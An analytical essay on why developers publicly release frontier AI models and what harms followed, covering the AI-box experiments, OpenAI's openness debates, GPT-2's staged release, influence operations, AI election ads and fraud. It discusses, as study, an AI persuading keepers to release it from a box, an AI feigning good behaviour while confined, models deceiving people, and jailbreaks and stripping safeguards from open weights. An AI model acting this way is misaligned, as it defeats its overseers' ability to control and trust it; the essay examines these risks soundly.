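# Public release of frontier AI models: developers' stated reasons and the harms that have materialised

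## What it means to release a model, and why many expected it would not happen

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Public release means letting anyone who signs up or pays use a model, or letting anyone download it. Developers have released most frontier models since 2022 in one of these ways, including some that they themselves rate as dangerous. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at the highest risk level in its own safety policy.

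Many people who thought about advanced AI in the 2000s assumed that whoever built a very capable machine would keep it isolated. They argued mainly about whether the isolation would work.

### Levels of access

Between a sealed machine and a free download lie several other arrangements, and a developer gives up some control at each step.

| Level | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it block a user or a request? | Can it recall the model? |
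|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Yes | Yes | Nothing to recall |
| Restricted access | Vetted organisations or people | Yes, within the terms of the contract | Yes | Yes |
| Public app or programming interface | Anyone who signs up or pays | Yes, within its privacy terms | Yes, if it spots the misuse | Yes, but not the answers already given |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | No | No | No |

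The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Unless the developer releases the weights openly, they stay on computers it controls, and users only send requests and receive answers. An app gives people a chat window. A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send the requests, so the developer often sees only the company and not the person typing. Internal use also carries risks. A thief can copy the weights, an employee can misuse the model, and a model being tested can do damage outside the laboratory.

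Developers also mix these levels. A company may sell a model to everyone but reserve its riskier abilities, such as finding flaws in software, for vetted users. In a staged release, a company releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm between steps. OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive models publicly so that the company and society can learn from each one before the next.

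Public apps limit misuse of a released model through measures called safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also use classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. The developer has to choose how strict to make a classifier, since a strict one also blocks biology students and honest security engineers. Monitoring and account bans catch some of what gets through. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of dangerous requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each question. With open weights, most of these safeguards can be removed, because whoever runs the model can leave out the classifier and train the model to stop refusing.

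Several developers have tied these measures to safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 to let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

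### The AI in a box

The classic statement of the sealed-machine idea comes from an opponent of it, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2002 he published a web page that opens with an imagined exchange. One person suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its original programmer, until the builders are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people, would persuade its keeper to let it out. The first person cannot imagine any argument that would work, since the keeper can always say no.

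Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter by role-play. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper in a private chat of at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to get out. He won against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20 at stake. According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, he later played three more rounds and lost two.

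Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, because the gatekeeper has to decide to let the AI out. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, as long as he keeps talking. Neither side may reveal anything afterwards except the result. Yudkowsky wanted this secrecy because he thought onlookers who read a transcript would say that they personally would have held firm.

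He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. The same man played the AI in all five games, and he accepted as opponents only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Because the winning arguments are secret, nobody can check whether they would persuade a trained keeper with real lives at stake. Still, the claim in dispute was that no argument could ever work, and a few wins by a mere human count against it.

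The experiment also gives some evidence of what people expected at the time. In a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky said it was aimed at people who kept saying they would build an AI and not let it out until it had convinced them it was friendly. They took it for granted that the AI would be sealed at first.

In a later paper, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, all then at Oxford, considered a milder form of the box. They studied the "oracle", an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. They reviewed ways of controlling one, found difficulties even there, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. An oracle is much like a chatbot, since both take in text and return text, but they differ in who uses them. The oracle in the literature had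 a few careful keepers, whereas OpenAI (2024), in a post about its dispute with Elon Musk, wrote that hundreds of millions of people used its free version every day.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider readership. He classed boxing among methods of "capability control", which limit what a system can do, and contrasted these with methods that shape its goals. He thought containment useful at best as a temporary, auxiliary measure. He also saw a flaw in the plan to release a boxed AI once it had been seen to behave well for long enough. A hostile AI would have the same reason as a friendly one to behave well while confined, since good behaviour would get it released.

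### Openness, and what OpenAI promised

A second debate, which people often confuse with the one about boxes, began with OpenAI's founding in late 2015 and concerned whether laboratories should publish their research. Musk, one of the founders, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have an overwhelming advantage. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) noted that safety researchers disagreed about openness and that many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power over AI.

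Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the fullest analysis. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He expected the near-term effects to be good on balance, because free software spreads benefits cheaply, but he worried about the last stretch before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers end up close together, and none of them can pause without losing their place. Suppose a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a two-year lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would lose first place, and in a large enough field at least one competitor will probably skip the work. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system slower or less able.

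Bostrom also saw arguments for openness. Outsiders may notice dangers that insiders have rationalised away, and openness makes it less likely that a small group captures the benefits. But he worried about a world in which many independent actors hold powerful technology. If a destructive microorganism becomes cheap to engineer and expensive to defend against, the chance that someone releases it grows with the number of people able to make it. His argument is the closest in this early literature to present-day concerns about public release, because the danger comes from users.

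He also considered a compromise in which a project starts open and becomes closed when the stakes rise. This would provide the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks. But he pointed out that a policy of openness that can be reversed is not a credible promise to share advanced AI.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested much the same sequence in a private email, which TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* dates to 2 January 2016. He was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI ability, in which open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build an unsafe system. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to rebut Musk's claim that it had betrayed its founding purpose.

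Sutskever wrote in the email that the "open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. A company could do this by selling its models as products while keeping the science secret, so the email does not show a plan to keep powerful models in-house.

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 likewise does not commit the company to withholding a dangerous model from customers. In it, OpenAI says it expects safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing". It commits to using any influence it has over the deployment of AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, for the benefit of all. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project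 and help it.

Competition was also a motive from the start. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

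### Should, would, and would it work

Discussions of this history tend to conflate three claims: that developers should seal very capable systems, that they would, and that sealing would work. Each claim requires different evidence, and a person can accept any one without accepting the others.

The AI-box games bear only on whether people could keep an AI sealed in if they tried. Yudkowsky's rules assume a gatekeeper who wants to keep the box shut and has sole power over it. Most containment papers of the period made a similar assumption, and examined whether containment would work rather than whether anyone would choose to build it.

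That developers would seal their systems is a prediction about companies, and it has fared badly. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares look back on it in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their telling, sceptics some fifteen years earlier thought no developer would be so foolish as to let an advanced AI act freely in the world. They now find the whole idea "rather quaint", since laboratories work hard to connect their systems to the internet and let them run code. Their explanation is commercial: an AI that can read a customer's email and search the web earns more than one that cannot, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. (How common the original expectation was is hard to establish. Much of the testimony comes, as here, from people who were arguing against it.)

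The two authors argue separately that a box would have failed anyway. They say an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. Once its builders want new technology from it, somebody has to carry out its instructions, including steps that no human fully understands, and this gives the AI a way to act outside the box. This argument is stronger than the 2002 version because it does not depend on the AI being a brilliant manipulator. It does depend on the AI being far more capable than the people checking its work, so it has less force against sealing a weaker system whose output experts can verify.

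The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, made a similar observation in a 2023 essay. *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI* quotes his summary of the earlier conventional wisdom on powerful AI, which was to avoid four things: teaching it to write code, linking it to the internet, offering it through a public API and starting an arms race. By then developers had done all four, though only the API item directly concerns public release.

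Some people in the field think AI safety advocates are partly to blame. The best-known safety writers spent years explaining that boxing would fail against a superintelligence, so, these critics say, nobody campaigned hard for boxing the weaker systems that came first, where it might have bought time. The argument is hard to test. Given the commercial incentives that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a campaign might have changed little.

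People still disagree outright about whether developers should keep such systems closed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that a handful of companies controlling superintelligence would be worse than spreading it widely, so OpenAI now wants "truly general AI" to reach as many people as possible. He accepts that extremely capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen, and says that society as a whole must prepare defences. He also expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026), which compared this document with the 2018 Charter, described his approach as democratising AI at all levels. OpenAI still makes the argument Musk made in 2015, although he has since left the company.

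The box literature was mainly about the danger of what the AI itself would do. Public release adds the danger of what people will do with it, since even a model with no aims of its own can help a criminal.

### Four questions about evidence

Arguments about release often rely on anecdotes, such as a frightening test result or a crime that involved a chatbot in some way. Four questions help to sort these anecdotes.

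1. Was the harm feared in advance?
2. Is there a documented case?
3. Was a publicly released model used?
4. Did the model give uplift?

Checking whether anyone feared a harm in advance shows how good the forecasts were. If developers warned of one danger and a different one occurred, their warnings were a poor guide and the case for learning from real use is stronger, although learning this way means that some people are harmed first. Only statements made before the release count, because almost everything looks foreseeable afterwards.

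A documented case is one of materialised harm, meaning that a model was used in an incident that damaged real people or systems, and that there is a court file, a police or company investigation, or a victim. Test results do not count. A model that finds a zero-day (a flaw the software's maker does not know about and has not fixed) in a laboratory has shown an ability, but harm materialises only when someone uses the flaw, for example to steal a company's data.

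Unreleased models can also cause harm, so it matters whether the model involved was public. If an internal system breaks out during a test, that is a reason for better containment, but it would have happened without any release. Likewise, a criminal's use of a stolen model is a security failure.

Uplift is usually the hardest to establish. It means how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the other tools available to them. For a given task one can write it as a difference between two probabilities:

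uplift = P(success with the model and all other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone)

In a controlled study, researchers might give one group of volunteers the internet and a second group the internet plus the model, and compare how many in each complete a task. Real crimes have no comparison group, and a fraudster who wrote his emails with a chatbot might have written them nearly as well without one. Even a small increase in success rates can matter if many people use the model, and public release increases the number who can. If the model raised the success rate of 10,000 would-be attackers by a tenth of a percentage point, about ten more would succeed.

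The baseline also changes, because once a capable model is free to download, it counts as one of the "other tools", and the next model of similar ability adds little danger by this measure. Developers can fairly point this out when they release a model. But if each of them reasons this way, the total danger can grow a good deal even though no single release appears to add much.

### Why few known cases prove little

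Several of the most serious dangers have few or no documented cases. This is more reassuring for some kinds of harm than for others.

When a harm is rare, a few years without it are only weak evidence that there is no risk. Suppose that a class of models has a 5 percent chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of four years without one is then 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. Someone who initially thought this hypothesis and no risk at all equally likely should, after those four years, still give the dangerous hypothesis about 45 percent. Models also keep changing, so a clean record for one generation is only indirect evidence about a more capable one.

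Harm can also occur without being publicly reported. If ten people had used a model for serious crimes, and each case had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light with the model named, the public would hear of none of them about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Victims of fraud rarely learn how the criminal wrote the message. A company that runs an app can search its logs for misuse, but it chooses what to publish. Downloaded weights have no central logs to search, so misuse is hardest to count for the type of release that is also hardest to control.

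A complicated attack can take years to plan, and damage to a person's mental health can take years to develop, but developers often replace a frontier model within a year. Safeguards also make it harder to interpret a lack of recorded harm. The model may have been unable to help, or its classifiers may have stopped those who tried to misuse it, and publishing the weights would be safe only in the first case.

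Still, if a feared harm would be common, quick and visible, such as a flood of machine-written spam or fake news, a year without reports of it is good evidence that the fear was exaggerated, at least for that model.

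## GPT-2, 2019: withheld over fears of fake text, then released

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that continues whatever text a person gives it. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the weights described above). OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and code. It released the other three versions over the next nine months.

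| 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four versions and began sharing the two largest with research partners |
| August | 774 million | Published its six-month report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

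(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older articles use those figures.)

Since each version was a download, OpenAI could control only the order and the pace.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four misuses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. The common worry was cost, because disinformation campaigns already employed people to write and a model could do the writing for almost nothing.

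OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was the right one. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped to keep their number small at first and to give researchers time to discuss when to publish such work, as biologists and computer security experts had long done.

OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" in May 2019, when it published the second version, which had 355 million parameters. It again based its decision partly on replication, judging that many groups could already train a similar model.

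In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published in November, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained why OpenAI was releasing the full model. They had found little evidence of misuse and many useful applications, such as completing code and correcting grammar. They also argued that secrecy no longer offered much protection, because motivated people could rebuild the model from OpenAI's existing descriptions. OpenAI added that although other groups had released larger models since August, it had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

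OpenAI's argument from credibility ratings is weaker than it looks. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. But the larger increase came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had released in August, when it wrote that the early Cornell results made it "generally more cautious". This is an early example of the shifting baseline described above.

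### What the partners and the monitoring found

The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. In one group of readers, 72 percent found the results credible, compared with 83 percent for real Times articles. The result therefore reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's output. A follow-up used a script to screen out obvious glitches. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. These studies support the fear that people would believe machine-written news, but they did not test whether it would change anyone's vote or behaviour.

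A second partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. Each resulting model wrote fairly consistent propaganda for its ideology. The researchers' experiment showed that this misuse was possible, but not that it had happened outside the research.

OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. If one post in a hundred on a website were machine-written, and the detector were right 95 percent of the time on both human and machine text, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes in 10,000 posts but also flag 495 real ones. About five flags in six would be wrong. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate.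 The Middlebury group was somewhat more hopeful. The existing detector it tested missed most of the propaganda but almost never flagged human writing, so even a few flags on one network of accounts would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no sign that they had written any code for it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement, and noted that the participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. They acknowledged that this method could not detect well-funded groups such as state agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring results are therefore decent evidence about amateurs, but much weaker evidence about the groups with the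 most means and motive to run a disinformation campaign.

### The critics and the reply

Much of the anger in February 2019 was about publicity. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and quoted researcher Matt Gardner's complaint that journalists had early access but no researcher he knew of did. Packt Hub collected tweets in which computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and AI researcher Mark Riedl called the affair "a win-win-win for OpenAI".

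The Next Web also objected that nobody had shown GPT-2 to be dangerous. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release, but OpenAI's representatives said only that they were not certain it was safe and that they were worried about text generators in general. The objection is a fair criticism of the headlines but less so of OpenAI's post, which was open about the doubt. Still, a company that tells reporters about a new product and its possible dangers in the same email should expect such headlines.

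A more serious complaint was that withholding the model hindered defenders more than well-funded attackers. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that training a copy would cost about $100,000. A foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay that, but many of the small organisations that might build defences could not. But he also thought a delay of even a couple of months would give people time to prepare, and he did not want AI researchers to release dangerous tools without warning. He concluded that he did not know what OpenAI should do.

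Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 with a fellow student at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, since such models were the best tools for spotting their own output. OpenAI's results partly contradict him. Its best detector used a model that does not generate text, and this beat a GPT-2 of similar size. Researchers still needed GPT-2's outputs to train a detector, but OpenAI had published a large set of them in May.

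Cohen was right that GPT-2 was easy to copy. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and Cohen and his colleague published their replication that month. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's policy therefore seems to have delayed public access to a comparable model by about six months.

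Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the decision without relying on GPT-2 having been dangerous. He told MIT Technology Review that a field hoping to build general AI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, partly agreed. She thought a staged release achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent. This is a reasonable case for practising on a model where mistakes have minor consequences. However, almost any result counts as practice, which weakens the argument, and a company that raises the alarm over a model that turns out to do little harm may find people slower to listen the next time.

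### Influence operations since then

People have since used public models to attempt the harms that OpenAI listed in 2019. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which can read ChatGPT's logs and has published reports on the accounts it bans. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, covers ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran.

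OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns in detail. In the first, operators posed as ordinary Americans on X and posted short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. In the second, accounts attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and one user called its social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Both groups wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for posts in other languages. The first group also asked for code to automate logins.

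Most of the posts that OpenAI found attracted little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far such operations spread. ChatGPT probably replaced translators and writers for these operators, which is a form of uplift, but it did not get them an audience. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured by a related point, that platforms catch abuse largely by looking at how accounts behave, regardless of who or what writes the posts.

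This evidence is limited because OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and here it was reporting on attacks against itself and its industry. It also sees only activity on its own service, and it noted that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weights models running on local machines.

### Elections and political advertising

Many people expected AI-made disinformation to do serious damage in 2024 because so many national elections were held that year. There was plenty of AI-made material, including a video described by NPR (2024) in which Suharto, the Indonesian dictator who died in 2008, endorsed the Golkar party's candidates. There was much less evidence that such material affected results. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, studied that year's European elections and found almost no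 evidence that AI had affected them.

Experts interviewed for PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gave some of the credit for the quiet year to new laws and to company rules, such as OpenAI's ban on using its services for political campaigns. If they are right, the quiet year is weaker evidence that the models were harmless. Measurement was also poor. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reported that a few months before the US vote, its own database of AI-made election content and three others each held fewer than 100 examples.

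Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 AI-made ads by May 2026. By early September it had identified at least 164, with spending of just under $80 million, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put spending at $137 million and reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million was over 3,000 times the 2024 total and that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That multiple implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, which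 is so low that some of the growth may come from more thorough tracking.

These sums measure how much campaigns paid to show the ads, not how many votes the ads won. After heavy Republican losses, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that strategists in the party thought campaigns were still learning to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates depicted most often in deepfakes (fabricated footage of real people), won his Senate race in Texas. The results show that such ads don't reliably win elections, but they don't show how the same candidates would have done with ordinary ads.

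The ads may even have lost votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that they backfire. Kreps, who had tested GPT-2's fake news for OpenAI seven years earlier, told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that distrust of AI was the one thing left and right seemed to agree on. In the same article, the law professor Nate Persily argued that the main danger is that politicians can dismiss real videos once voters know that any video could be fake. Counting ads would not measure that harm, which could grow even if no fake ever fooled anyone.

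Conversation may persuade better than advertising. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* mentions several recent studies in which language models persuaded people of true and false statements better than humans did, and moved voters' preferences more than traditional video ads. But people in an experiment have agreed to take part, unlike most voters. The article also describes a Democratic-aligned group that hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters in a Wisconsin Supreme Court race. Convos had just over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, a response rate of about one percent. If one in twenty of those conversations had changed a vote, a generous assumption, that would be about 500 votes in a race the group's candidate won by a large margin. Campaigns could still reach many more people if voters get used to talking to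 chatbots about politics.

GPT-2 produced only text, so it could not have made any of the video ads. It also could not have held a reliable conversation about a candidate's voting record. The fear in 2019 was about written material, which the trackers are worst at finding. The Wesleyan group looks for disclaimers, press reports and AI visuals, so it would probably miss an ad with real pictures and a script written by a chatbot.

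### Spam and fraud

Fraud offers the clearest examples of real victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a "pig butchering" scam, in which criminals build up a friendship or romance with someone before taking their money. The scammers often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and made contact by replying to their posts about golf. They used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker. People have long recognised scams partly by their awkward English, so ChatGPT plausibly made this one somewhat more effective.

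No one knows how much more money such scammers take because of AI. They ran the same schemes before ChatGPT with human-written scripts. National fraud totals alone cannot show this, because they don't isolate the effect of using AI to write the messages. The text is also only one part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use several companies' models at different stages.

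GPT-2 would have been of little use for a long exchange with a phishing victim. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get convincing template messages from it without close human supervision. That difficulty protected people from automated phishing in 2019, but it no longer does.

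GPT-2 was better suited to writing fake product reviews, which are short and formulaic and need no reply. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which Adelani and others trained GPT-2 further on Amazon and Yelp reviews and produced fakes that people found convincing. Adelani's team used the 124-million-parameter version, which OpenAI had released on the first day.

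## ChatGPT and the first Claude, 2022–2023: releasing to learn and to keep up

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each had a chatbot that the public had never used. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic, a start-up of about 50 people founded by former OpenAI staff, kept its chatbot, Claude, in-house until releasing it the following March. Developers still justify releasing powerful models largely with the reasons these two companies gave.

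### Two decisions

Anthropic finished training the first Claude around the middle of 2022. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME magazine, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. He chose further internal safety testing instead, because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

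OpenAI treated the launch as a minor event. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a free "research preview" for collecting feedback, and as the latest step in its iterative deployment. It warned that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, had not noticed the launch.

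ChatGPT did not run on OpenAI's best model when it launched. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that it had spent more than six months making the model safer between the end of training and release. It must therefore have had GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back their strongest models in late 2022, but OpenAI released a weaker one to the public in the meantime.

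Anthropic began offering Claude more broadly on 14 March 2023. Its *Introducing Claude* (2023) mentions a few months of closed testing with partners such as Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. Six days before the release, the company had explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it at first put safety research ahead of public deployment, but was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

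Amodei has since talked more about the race. He told TIME he suspected that holding Claude back was right, but said it was "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview reported by NDTV in 2026, he said Anthropic had feared an arms race and released Claude only once someone else had started one. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. These accounts are compatible, since a company that wants to avoid a race has good reason not to show its rivals something much better than they have. But they all date from after ChatGPT's success, when the delay already looked commercially damaging and far-sighted.

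### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI set out its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, and added to it that April and again in 2025. OpenAI's starting point was that even extensive laboratory testing could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models. It had some evidence for this from GPT-3, which it had offered to developers and researchers since June 2020. The company reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

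The second part of the argument is that society needs time to adjust to AI. People and institutions learn what AI does by using it, and OpenAI wanted them to adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low.

Both points favour small steps. If a company worked in secret for ten years and then released the result, everyone would meet all of its effects at once, and the company would have had no practice in handling them. OpenAI wanted to avoid such "one shot to get it right" situations by releasing weaker systems first. *Planning for AGI and beyond* also argues against waiting too long. If research stood still while manufacturers went on making chips, a later breakthrough could use all the accumulated hardware at once, known as a compute overhang, and abilities would jump. Many at OpenAI therefore thought it safest to reach AGI soon, but with abilities rising slowly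 in the final stage.

In 2025 OpenAI presented this as a change of mind. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap and withheld GPT-2 as practice for that moment. The company now expected a continuous series of more useful systems, each of which teaches developers how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

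The point about laboratory testing supports letting outsiders use a model, but not necessarily letting everyone use it. Anthropic learned from a handful of partners, and OpenAI learned from developers who used GPT-3. In April 2023, OpenAI described its method as gradual release to "a steadily broadening group of people". That describes both of those cases better than it describes ChatGPT, which anyone could use from the first day. The case for public release depends on the second point, about society adapting, and OpenAI has some evidence for it. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that had worried Amodei for years, and Amodei testified to the US Senate within eight months of the launch.

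### Small steps, visible harms and reversible mistakes

The argument works only if the steps really are small, if harms show up early, and if developers can reverse their mistakes.

ChatGPT was a small technical step. It came from a series of models that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI called it a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT. But it reached at least ten times as many people in its first week as anyone in the betting pool had guessed. So a developer can release a small technical advance without knowing that it will have a large effect on society. The public also has to adapt to releases from every developer, and each developer controls only its own.

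Anthropic doubted that progress would be so smooth. In *Core views* it wrote that large models differ in kind from smaller ones, partly because of sudden and unpredictable changes, and that some problems might appear only once a system is clever enough to deceive people. If that is right, developers may learn little about the models that matter most from years of experience with weak ones. OpenAI partly conceded this in 2025, when it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

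Some harms take longer to notice than others. Users noticed ChatGPT's wrong answers at once, and OpenAI can look for misuse in its own logs. Damage to a person's mental health can build up over months of private conversation, as some families allege happened with the later model GPT-4o. OpenAI did report progress on the faults it could see, saying that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. That figure doesn't show how much OpenAI learned from releasing ChatGPT, because GPT-4 was a different model and had also undergone months of safety work in the laboratory.

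Although OpenAI could correct or withdraw ChatGPT at any time, it could not undo the reaction of its rivals and their investors, which Perrigo describes as a frenzy that reshaped the whole industry. *Planning for AGI and beyond* named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the dangers that might lead OpenAI to change its plans for continuous deployment, but gave no test for recognising when that point had come. The essay also listed open-sourcing as another way to spread AI, although a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

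Some harms are also too severe to learn about by letting them happen. If the first serious misuse of a model caused an epidemic, it would be the kind of shock that gradual release is supposed to prevent. OpenAI accepts that there is a limit, and wrote in 2025 that it might restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only tools that a model had developed. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it said that obviously no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. The argument for iterative deployment was therefore fairly good for the chatbots of 2022, whose faults were mostly frequent, minor and fixable, but it gets weaker as models become able to help cause rare and severe harms.

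### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic argued in *Core views* that AI might transform the world within a decade and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. It thought researchers would make little progress on this without experiments, and that the experiments needed the largest models, for several reasons. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce convincing evidence of it.

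Anthropic added that buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who want to study a model's inner workings, or change how it learns, need to develop it themselves. The company admitted that this created a difficult trade-off because safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

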